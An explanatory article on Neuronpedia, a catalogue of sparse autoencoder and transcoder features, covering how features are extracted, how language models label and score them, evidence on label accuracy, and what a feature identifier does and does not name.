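# Neuronpedia as a catalogue of interpretability features: duplicates, split features and what an identifier means

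## What Neuronpedia is and what its features are

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It hosts tens of millions of features. A feature is a small component that researchers extract from a language model's internal numbers with a second, much simpler network, and it tends to become active on one kind of text. Each feature has its own page with statistics, example texts and usually a short label. Language models wrote most of these labels. Researchers use the site to look up what a model represents as it reads a sentence, to alter the model's behaviour and to trace how it arrived at an answer.

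One entry on Neuronpedia is for a feature that responds to mentions of neurons, the brain cells. The entry has two labels, including "mentions of neurons and related concepts in a scientific context". Below them are two lists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. When the feature is active, it pushes the model towards predicting the tokens in one list, such as " neuron" (with a score of 1.12), " neurons" (1.07) and "ergic" (0.91), the ending of words like "dopaminergic". It pushes the model away from those in the other, such as " Martian" and " Akron", which have no obvious connection with neurons or with each other. The feature's activation density is 0.032%, so it is active on about three tokens in 10,000.

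### Activations and neurons

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many interpretability researchers still use, passes each token of a text through twelve layers. At every layer it holds a list of 768 numbers for that token, called an activation. The layers share a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. By layer 9, the vector for the token "bank" contains information about the word itself and whatever the earlier layers computed from the surrounding text, for instance that the sentence is about money.

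Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back into the stream. Interpretability research began with the obvious approach of studying models neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons why most researchers moved on: a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and a single fact seems to involve many neurons at once.

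The best-known example of a neuron that is hard to interpret, found in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which works tolerably well as long as few concepts are present at once. On this view, researchers should study the directions instead of the neurons, and they need another tool to recover those directions.

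That view was challenged in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the image model behind the classic examples, and blames the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on both a question about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and a question about the Gospels, for the evangelist. The neuron looks incoherent if one considers only what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

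A model can still be slow to read even when its neurons can be described. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. The large number of neurons needed is a good reason to want a description with fewer active parts.

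### How a sparse autoencoder works

A dictionary, in this field, is a trained set of directions that rewrites activations as sums of a few active parts. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

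$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is the list of $m$ feature strengths, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how well the activation lines up with each row. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts those measurements up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the second line, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature adds when it is active, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant the decoder always adds.

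Training adjusts the two matrices and the two shifts to make this loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Training also holds the decoder directions to a fixed length, since otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by scaling the strengths down and lengthening the directions to compensate.

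As a toy example of this mechanism, suppose activations have only two numbers, and the model uses them to represent three topics: cats in the direction (1, 0), Texas in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and law in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). The three directions are 120 degrees apart. Neither number can be interpreted by itself. For example, a text about Texas at strength 2 gives (−1, 1.73) and a text about law at strength 2 gives (−1, −1.73), so a first number of −1 could mean either topic.

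An SAE with three features can use the three directions as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with the shifts set to zero. A text about cats at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder's measurements are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which matches the activation exactly. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty.

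A text about cats in Texas is harder to reconstruct. With cats at strength 2 and Texas at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the measurements are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The Texas feature does not activate, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) and the loss is 0.90. The true strengths of 2, 1 and 0 would give a loss of only 0.3, but this encoder cannot produce them. If cats and Texas often appeared together, training could lower the loss by giving "cats in Texas" its own feature, provided the dictionary had room for a fourth.

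The training loss does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers hope that if a few reusable parts reconstruct the activations well, those parts will tend to match concepts people have words for. Some do, but "feature" refers to every learned unit of a dictionary, including those that match no concept.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. According to Neuronpedia, 9-res-jb, which Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just before layer 9, has 24,576 features, or 32 for every number in the activation. Others have hundreds of thousands. Labelling them all by hand would be impractical. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline that uses language models to write the labels and then scores them.

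### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds the same activation that it reads. A transcoder reads the input of a layer's MLP block and tries to predict the block's output. The formulas stay the same except for the target. If $x$ is what goes into the block and $y$ is what comes out, the loss becomes

$$L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

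An SAE feature describes something present at one point in the model, such as "this text is about Texas", while a transcoder feature describes a step of computation. For example, a transcoder feature might respond to "Dallas" in its input and add "Texas" to its output. This is why attribution graphs, the diagrams that trace how a model reached an answer on one prompt, use transcoders.

The two kinds of page look almost the same on the site. On Neuronpedia, feature 2655 of a transcoder for layer 25 of Google's Gemma-2-2B has two labels, "proper nouns, especially names and places" and "News events". The transcoder's configuration name lists a width of 16k and an average of 41 active features, so about one feature in 400 is active on a typical token.

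### From a labelling game to a catalogue

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had earlier founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI and more data from Neuroscope, a neuron browser by the researcher Neel Nanda. It soon became a game in which players wrote explanations of what each neuron responded to, and language models scored them. In the launch post, *Neuronpedia*, Lin presented it as a future Wikipedia for neurons, to which players could contribute without technical knowledge. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, and it collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

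The game served only one research question. Lin closed it in early 2024 at Bloom's urging and turned the site into a service for interpretability researchers, most of whom were working with SAEs by then. An API followed in March 2024. On 31 March 2025, Lin published the code and data so anyone could run a private copy or load a new dictionary into one.

Much of what the site added in 2026 was something other than dictionaries. In January it was still uploading pages for Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 3 models. According to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the set includes SAEs, transcoders, cross-layer transcoders (whose features can write to several later layers) and crosscoders (whose features span several layers at once). In May the site added natural language autoencoders, a collaboration with the AI company Anthropic, in which one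 model describes an activation in ordinary prose and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

The Jacobian Lens, also from Anthropic, followed in July. It shows which words a model represents internally without writing them. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spiders" ranks first in the lens's list before the model answers. Neither tool produces numbered features for a catalogue.

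The November 2026 post *"Neuron"pedia and ICA Lens* returned the site to its first subject, neurons. Neuronpedia summarises the additions as 8.6 million neurons from 9 models, 1.3 million community explanations and ICA Lens. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) use independent component analysis, an older statistical method that searches for directions along which the distribution of activations is as unlike a bell curve as possible. The reasoning is that activation along a meaningful direction stays near zero on most text and rises sharply on some of it. The method gives far fewer directions than an SAE. Liu and Han compared each of their directions with the nearest SAE direction and found that a few pairs were close but many were not. The catalogue now contains neurons as well as SAE and ICA directions, which divide the same activations in different ways.

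Neuronpedia belongs to Decode Research, which also maintains SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs. Its listed supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Anthropic is also a large contributor of material, and five of the nine releases featured on the home page come from the company or its fellows programme.

### How large the catalogue is

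The site's own counts do not add up to a single total, because each one covers something different.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | more than 60 million | latents, features and concepts from 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations |
| 28 January 2026 | more than 64 million | SAE and transcoder features from 10 Gemma 3 models |
| November 2026 | 50 million | latents and vectors open to search |
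| November 2026 | 8.6 million | neurons from 9 models |

Lin gave the figure for March 2025. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) gave the one for January 2026 in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, and noted that some of the pages were still unfinished. The two figures add up to more than 124 million, over twice the number on the home page. Either the home page has an old figure or search reaches only part of the catalogue. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the data grew from more than four terabytes to more than five, and the list of models grew from 11 to 43.

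### Many dictionaries, and the units that would unify them

The dictionaries on Neuronpedia come from separate projects, each with its own choice of model, width and training method. Contributors include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Apollo Research, Fudan University's OpenMOSS team and several individuals. GPT-2 Small has several dictionaries, including Bloom's, with 24,576 features per layer, and a layer 6 dictionary from a project by Apollo Research and Jordan Taylor, with 46,080 features on Neuronpedia. For Gemma-2-2B, David Chanin trained "Matryoshka" dictionaries of about 32,000 features, in which the first part of the feature list is trained to give a decent reconstruction without the rest. A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has a width of 262k on Neuronpedia.

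The same topics often recur on Neuronpedia, both across dictionaries and within a single one. A feature in a Google DeepMind dictionary at layer 17 promotes " Texas", " Dallas" and " Austin". A feature in one of Chanin's dictionaries, at layer 8, is labelled "mentions of the state of Texas", although the top token in its list is " ExecuteAsync", a piece of computer code. In 6-res-jb, Bloom's dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, one label for feature 21385 is "occurrences of the word 'cat'", and another feature promotes " kittens" and " paws".

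All of this would be easy to sort out if models had canonical units. These are a hypothetical set of features, for a given model and layer, with three properties:

- The set is unique. Any sound training method, from any random starting point, arrives at the same features, apart from their order and scale.
- It is complete. Its members account for everything the activations represent, so a larger dictionary would find nothing new.
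- Its members are indivisible. None of them breaks down into simpler features.

Neuronpedia files each feature under the dictionary it came from. Experiments with dictionaries of different widths count against the existence of canonical units. If such units existed, every good dictionary for a layer would list the same units in a different order, and a dictionary too small for the whole list would hold part of it. Neuronpedia could then give each unit one page and one permanent number, and a table could translate every team's numbering into these numbers. Two entries would be duplicates exactly when they pointed to the same unit, and a label checked once would hold for every copy.

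## What an entry shows and how far its label can be trusted

Without canonical units to refer to, a reader has to judge each Neuronpedia entry by what is on its page. *SAE Features*, the site's guide to these pages, calls them dashboards. Most of a dashboard is measurements, which anyone could reproduce by running the same text through the same model and dictionary. The label is a guess, usually made by a language model, about what those measurements have in common.

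### The parts of a feature page

To build a dashboard, the site runs a sample of text through the model and records how active the feature is on every token. For feature 26 of 5-res-jb, Bloom's dictionary for GPT-2 Small just before layer 5, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 excerpts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each excerpt is 128 tokens long, so the sample has about 3.1 million tokens. The top activating texts are the excerpts where the feature reached its highest activations. Activation density counts every token on which the feature was active, however weakly.

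Other dashboards use different samples. For a feature of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model, Neuronpedia used 238,145 excerpts of 512 tokens each from conversations with chatbots, or about 122 million tokens in total. A feature active on one token in a million would have about three examples in the GPT-2 sample and about 120 in this one. Densities from the two samples are also hard to compare because they depend on the kind of text. For example, a feature for greetings will be active far more often in conversations than on web pages.

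The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, which the site calls positive and negative logits, need no sample. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open-source tools for labelling features, gives the calculation in a July 2024 post. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. For a single token $v$, this gives

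$$s_v = u_v \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the decoder direction and $u_v$ is the row of the matrix for that token. If $s_v$ is 1.54, a feature active at strength 2 adds 3.08 to the token's logit, leaving aside the rescaling that the model applies just before its output. The calculation also leaves out every layer between the feature and the output. Those layers read the residual stream as well, and they can turn the feature's contribution into something that neither list shows.

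Some dashboards have a "neuron alignment" panel, which lists the numbers in the activation that the decoder direction weights most heavily. In an entry whose promoted tokens are forms of "embed", Neuronpedia lists the top three at 0.5% of the total weight each, so no single number in the activation corresponds to that feature.

The configuration block names the exact dictionary, so a researcher can download it, and lists the text used to train it. These details sometimes affect how the examples should be read. For feature 2146 of 20-gemmascope-res-16k, a Google DeepMind dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia lists a training context of 1,024 tokens but dashboard excerpts of 128. If the feature depended on something 500 tokens earlier, the excerpts would be too short to show it.

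Live testing lets users go beyond the sample by typing any text and seeing how active the feature is on each token. They can also vote for a label, write their own or leave a comment.

### What turns a feature on and what it does to the output

The GPT-2 and Gemma features just mentioned make a useful pair, because their labels look equally clear and their promoted tokens do not.

| | gpt2-small/5-res-jb/26 | gemma-2-9b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/2146 |
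|---|---|---|
| Labels | "mentions of blog posts"; "references to blog posts and related content" | "mentions of 'source' in various contexts, particularly related to files and data"; "the word 'source' and contexts related to sourcing information" |
| Top promoted tokens | " Hector" (0.71), " ][" (0.67), " Mehran" (0.66) | " source" (1.54), " Source" (1.47), "source" (1.46) |
| Some suppressed tokens | "sych" (−0.76), "ranch" (−0.75), "Reviewer" (−0.73) | " ProgressDialog" (−0.60), " pestaña" (−0.56), " onItemClick" (−0.55) |
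| Density | 0.694% | 0.087% |
| Sample | 24,576 excerpts from OpenWebText | 24,576 excerpts from the Pile, a mixed collection of text |

The labels describe what turns each feature on, whereas the promoted tokens show how it affects the output. The models that wrote the labels were given only activating text. The Gemma feature's label and promoted tokens agree. It responds to the word "source", and nine of its top ten promoted tokens are forms of that word or contain it, while the tenth, "ource", is a fragment of it. The GPT-2 feature's promoted tokens are unrelated to its label. They include the names "Hector" and "Mehran", and most of the others are punctuation and word fragments.

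The blog-post label could still be right, because seven layers of GPT-2 Small run after feature 26 and its effect may work through them. The feature's density is a better reason for doubt. It was active on 0.694% of the tokens in the sample, which is about 21,800 tokens, or one in 144. That is a lot for mentions of blog posts, even on web pages, so the label may fit only the strongest examples. Live testing could settle this.

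A feature's trigger and effect are sometimes nearly opposite. One feature in a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B is labeled "explains" on Neuronpedia, but it most strongly suppresses the token " explains" (−0.94) and most strongly promotes " what" (0.79) and " how" (0.75). This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, since "what" or "how" is likely to follow "explains", and a second "explains" is unlikely. But the label would mislead a user who wanted the model to write "explains" more often, so choosing features for steering requires checking their effects.

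EleutherAI distinguishes input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the prediction. One feature in layer 4 of Pythia, a small open model, was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. A Llama model could not label it from the activating text alone. When it was also given the list of tokens the feature promotes, which included " her", " she" and " herself", it revised its answer to cover female pronouns. EleutherAI adds that the distinction is blurry, because a feature with an obvious trigger may also have effects that are missing from its label.

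### How language models write the labels

All four labels in the table come from one method, the token-activation pair. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, OpenAI published it for neurons and Lin adapted it for the site. The program takes texts that strongly activate the feature and lists each text's tokens with the feature's activation on each token. It then asks a language model, the explainer, what the tokens with high activations have in common, and uses the answer as the label.

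Different explainers can produce conflicting labels from the same evidence. For feature 3553 of 6-res-jb in Gemma-2B, GPT-4o-mini generated a label mentioning "economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o generated one mentioning "names of places or locations". The sample text the site shows beside both labels includes part of a journal citation, "barriers. Science of the Total Environment", which neither label fits very well.

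A later method, *np_max-act-logits*, also shows the explainer something about the feature's output. The explainer sees the token where the feature peaked, 24 tokens of text around it and the ten tokens the feature most promotes. Neuronpedia designed the method to imitate the labels Anthropic used in its attribution graphs, and the results are often a single word, such as "inclusion" or "bleed". Labels from different models can still conflict. Feature 1 of a layer 0 dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has the label "con" from one Gemini model and "science/tech" from a small GPT model. The example text, which describes a medical study, includes the phrase "non-consecutively included". The Gemini model seems to have labelled the word fragment, and the GPT model the kind of document.

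Other variants change what the explainer is given and how it should answer. In May 2025 Neuronpedia produced *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which adds promoted tokens to OpenAI's method, along with an instruction to avoid stock openings like "phrases related to". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, which produced the "explains" label above, leaves out the promoted tokens. Much of the labelling for Gemma 3 uses another Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, which gives the explainer few instructions and relies on its ability. In one case the explainer, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, gave no answer, and the label for feature 262094 of a layer 5 transcoder is instead a long stretch of the model's working notes, including a reminder to answer in 3 to 20 words.

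These methods all start from the feature's strongest activations. When EleutherAI compared ways of choosing examples for GPT-2 dictionaries, labels written from the top examples alone were too narrow and scored worse than labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. A hosted label will therefore not describe many of a feature's weak activations, as may be happening with the blog-post feature.

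### How a label gets its score

A score measures how well someone who knows only the label could predict when the feature is active. OpenAI's original test, simulation, has a language model guess the feature's strength on every token, then correlates the guesses with the real strengths. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, simulation with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 per million features, compared with $125 for its own tests, which are part of the labelling library now called Delphi.

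Detection and fuzzing are two of the cheaper tests of a label. In detection, a language model is given the label and a handful of excerpts, and it picks out the excerpts that should activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 excerpts in which the feature did not activate. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

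Neuronpedia runs its own version of fuzzing, with 100 activating excerpts (ten from each tenth of the range) and 100 non-activating ones with random tokens highlighted. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of activating excerpts and $TP$ is the number of those that the judge recognised. $N$ is the number of non-activating excerpts and $TN$ is the number of those that the judge rejected. If the judge recognises 90 of the 100 activating excerpts and rejects 70 of the 100 non-activating ones, the label scores 0.80. A judge who answers yes every time produces a score of 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means the label didn't help.

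The non-activating excerpts make this an easy test. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a random excerpt will hardly ever have "stop" highlighted, so the label would score close to 1. EleutherAI's version of fuzzing is harder because the wrongly highlighted tokens are in texts that activate the feature, and its judges almost completely failed to spot them. When EleutherAI reversed the test and asked a language model to write sentences that fit a label, for many labels the sentences did not activate the feature.

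Many entries have no score. The Gemma-3-4B-IT feature with the chat sample is labelled "describing verbs and nouns", which would fit much of any text, and Neuronpedia displays "No Scores" beneath the label.

### Labels from natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 the site's developers tried labelling features without example texts. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the verbalizer, the half of a natural language autoencoder that writes the prose, and gave it a feature's vector in place of an activation. For some features of Gemma-3-27B-IT, it produced a passable label that matched the top activating texts. They call the work "super unscientific" and cannot explain why it sometimes succeeds. The method is appealing because it is cheaper than using a frontier model and does not depend on the wording of a prompt or the choice of examples.

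They also built three ways of scoring existing labels. One passes the label to the reconstructor, the other half, and measures how closely the direction of the resulting vector matches the feature's. This method almost always gave very bad scores, even to reasonable labels. The reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, while a feature's direction is only one of many parts of an activation, so the two vectors may not be comparable. Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error of this kind and think the vector probably has to be moved closer to the model's real activations first.

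The other two scores worked better. Both compare the wording of the existing label with a description of the feature that the verbalizer writes. One uses the whole description and the other uses only the last paragraph, which did slightly better because these verbalizers write three paragraphs and discuss the token itself in the third. Both scores measure whether two labels agree, and since verbalizers sometimes make things up, agreement is weaker evidence than a test against the feature's activations.

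### How many features have labels, and how many labels are right

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the site's labels in a study of how language models judge summaries. They had Gemma 3 rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and looked for features that were active mostly on summaries experts had rated highly, or mostly on summaries experts had rated poorly. They found 140 such features at layer 53. When they queried Neuronpedia's API, 113 of these (81%) had a label. The site had no entries for layer 53 of Qwen 3.5, the other model they studied.

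The labels they did find were of little use for the question. The largest recognisable groups concerned numbers or quantities (36 features) and code or markup (21), and only a few labels concerned writing quality. Yet a simple classifier that used 74 of the features agreed with the experts' coherence ratings better than Gemma's own scores did (0.681 against 0.500, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A label written from general text can be accurate about that text and still show nothing about what the feature does in a particular task.

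Many labels are inaccurate even about general text. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of width 262k, at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. For 155 of them, the top activating texts had no coherent pattern. The hosted label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. This figure should not be applied to the whole catalogue, because it comes from one very wide dictionary, and Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among its low-numbered features. Most of the failures in the sample were not caused by the explainer, because those features had no coherent pattern to describe.

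Even a correct label may be broader than the feature. Ordinary scoring checks whether texts that activated the feature fit the label, but it hardly tests whether texts that fit the label activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, had it write ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. They applied this method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

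Because the model may have written texts that were not really similar, Tian and colleagues had people compare the failed texts with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine ones. About 6% of the well-scored features therefore miss at least half of the texts they seem to be about. The study had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the sampled features, mostly because they were too rare or needed a longer context, and how those would have done is unknown. A user who finds a feature for harmful requests cannot assume that a request is harmless because the feature does not activate on it.

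A high score also does not show that a feature is a real part of the model, because dictionaries that have barely learned their directions can score almost as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random. They labelled 200 features from each dictionary with GPT-4o-mini and tested each label on 100 excerpts, half of which activated the feature. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normally trained ones.

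It is debatable how random the baselines were. In the one that came closest to normal training, each decoder direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point and the encoder trained freely, so the dictionary could still learn a great deal. A dictionary with a completely random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not as a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

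### Labels as leads

The best argument for labels is that they are cheap and users can check them. EleutherAI suggested using cheap labels to identify features that might matter, and slower, more detailed methods to find out what those features do. It never proposed the labels as final descriptions. At 2024 prices, labelling a million features with GPT-4o mini cost about $160. Labels let a user check a few dozen candidates by hand instead of reading through a million unlabelled features, which would be impractical.

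There is also evidence that the better labels contain real information. After their discouraging hand check, Meng and colleagues used a language model to discard labels that were vague or did not fit their examples, and trained Gemma 3 models on the rest. The trained model, called a verbalizer, produces a label from a feature's decoder direction alone, without the activating texts. On features not used in training, the best version's labels agreed with 52% to 56% of the hosted labels in two samples from across the dictionary, and with 80.5% in a sample of low-numbered features. Before training, the same model's labels agreed with under 3%. The standard was lenient, since a broader or narrower version of the same idea counted as agreement, but labels that were mostly noise could not have produced this result.

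Where the verbalizer and the site differed, the hosted label was sometimes merely too general. The site labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer labels it "forever", the token it peaks on in text after text. Another feature has a hosted label describing energetic social activities, while the verbalizer's label is "lively atmosphere". It peaks on the word "lively", even in texts about debates. A user could find this out in a minute by trying each feature on a few sentences of their own.

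Good test sentences include near misses. For the "source" feature, a user could try "source code", "the source of the river", "origin" and "sauce". If only the first two activate the feature, it responds to the word. If "origin" also activates it, the meaning matters too.

### One feature with several labels, and several features with one

Even a correct label describes an entry without identifying it. The same entry can have several labels. Feature 4668 of 1-res-jb in GPT-2 Small has two on Neuronpedia, "numbers or quantities" and one about instances of the word "scores". A reader who saw them separately would take them for different features. Feature 164 of a layer 18 dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has three, all about scores or scoring, which differ mainly in how specific they are.

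Several entries can also share a label, so the label can't be used to tell them apart. In one dictionary, Neuronpedia has a feature for the name "Max" that promotes "imus", "imil" and "imize", which complete words like "Maximus" and "Maximize". The dictionary for the next layer has another feature for the name "Max", with the same three tokens at the top of its list.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how common this is in a set of 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, across 18 layers. To measure how much a label narrows the choice, McCann used the average uncertainty that remains after reading it:

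$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that have label $a$. If every label were unique, $H$ would be zero. For these features it is 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven candidates. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits.

McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat even more often, but did not test this. In the one relevant count, they repeated less often. The 113 labelled features that Haldar and colleagues looked up had 111 distinct labels, and only "numbers and currency" and "three" appeared twice. But the two sets of features are very different. McCann's covers many layers and includes many features about grammar, while Haldar's comes from one layer of one dictionary. Both studies also count only exact repeats, so "score of or on" and "'score' or 'scores'" would count as different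 labels.

Ordinary scores cannot detect the problem, because two features that are active on the same texts and have the same label get the same detection score, however high. McCann proposes a test that pairs a feature with its closest neighbours. The judge sees one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only the neighbour, and uses the label to decide which text activates the feature. A label that fits both texts equally well would score about 0.5. The test would take roughly 32 times as many judgements as ordinary detection, and McCann has not yet run it.

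Until labels pass that kind of test, a statement like "the model uses a plural-nouns feature here" does not identify which feature is meant, and McCann's set has 101 candidates.

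## What a feature identifier names

Each feature on Neuronpedia has a unique address, though two features can share a label. According to the documentation for Neuronpedia's Python library, an address consists of a model, a source and an index. In gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232, the model is Gemma-2-2B and the source is 3-gemmascope-att-16k. The 3 is the layer, "gemmascope" is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, "att" is attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) and "16k" is the number of features, about 16,000. The index, 4232, is the feature's position among them.

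Neuronpedia's web addresses identify a feature by its model, source and index, separated by slashes, as in gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232. An older Neuronpedia guide uses the pattern MODEL@SOURCE:INDEX, which would make the same identifier gemma-2-2b@3-gemmascope-att-16k:4232. A program can fetch the entry as structured data by putting /api/feature/ before the slashed version.

Source names are less regular. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives their pattern as layer, description, author. For example, 9-res-jb stands for layer 9, residual stream, Joseph Bloom. The Gemma Scope names, however, have a project and a width but no author, and the source for the plain neurons in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small is just "5". All these names start with the layer number, and whatever follows it is the name of the source set. The set res-jb has twelve dictionaries, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small.

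An identifier can refer to a vector that a user uploaded, such as a "dinosaurs" vector for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, rather than a dictionary feature. The Python library uses the same three parts for both. Indexes are currently integers, but the library treats them as text, and its documentation warns that the use of integers may change.

### How a dictionary gets its name

People choose source names by hand. The README in Neuronpedia's code repository explains the process, using one of Chanin's Matryoshka dictionaries as an example. The researcher uploads the trained weights to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, then adds an entry to a file in SAELens that lists the dictionaries the library can load. The entry gives the location of the weights, the average number of active features and the name the researcher expects the dictionary to have on Neuronpedia.

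Next, the researcher runs SAEDashboard, which takes between half an hour and a few hours to collect the data for the feature pages. The researcher has to enter the name of the source set again as a setting. A script converts the results to Neuronpedia's format, and the researcher emails the site to arrange the upload. Anyone running a copy of Neuronpedia can then import the data.

By the end, one dictionary has a different name in each place:

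| Place | Name of Chanin's layer 0 dictionary |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | chanind/gemma-2-2b-batch-topk-matryoshka-saes-w-32k-l0-40, in the folder standard/blocks.0.hook_resid_post |
| SAELens | gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc, with the ID blocks.0.hook_resid_post |
| Neuronpedia, according to the README | gemma-2-2b/0-matryoshka-res-dc |

The Hugging Face name includes the width (32k) and the average number of active features (40), which the Neuronpedia name omits. The README's version of the Neuronpedia name also differs from the one in use. On the live release page, Chanin's *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* lists the source as 0-res-matryoshka-dc, with "res" and "matryoshka" in the opposite order. The README may have an early or mistyped version, since it describes the field as the name a researcher expects. A program that relied on it would still request the wrong source.

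### Why the index has no meaning of its own

A feature's index is its position in the dictionary's weight matrices. Feature 650 corresponds to row 650 of the encoder matrix and column 650 of the decoder matrix, counting from zero. The index has no other meaning, because the dictionary would work equally well with its features in any order.

In this example, file A stores the toy dictionary's three features in the order cats, Texas, law, and file B stores the same features in the order law, cats, Texas. Both files are applied to the text about cats in Texas, whose activation is (1.5, 0.87).

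| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 | cats | law |
| Feature 1 | Texas | cats |
| Feature 2 | law | Texas |
| Feature strengths | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 0 |
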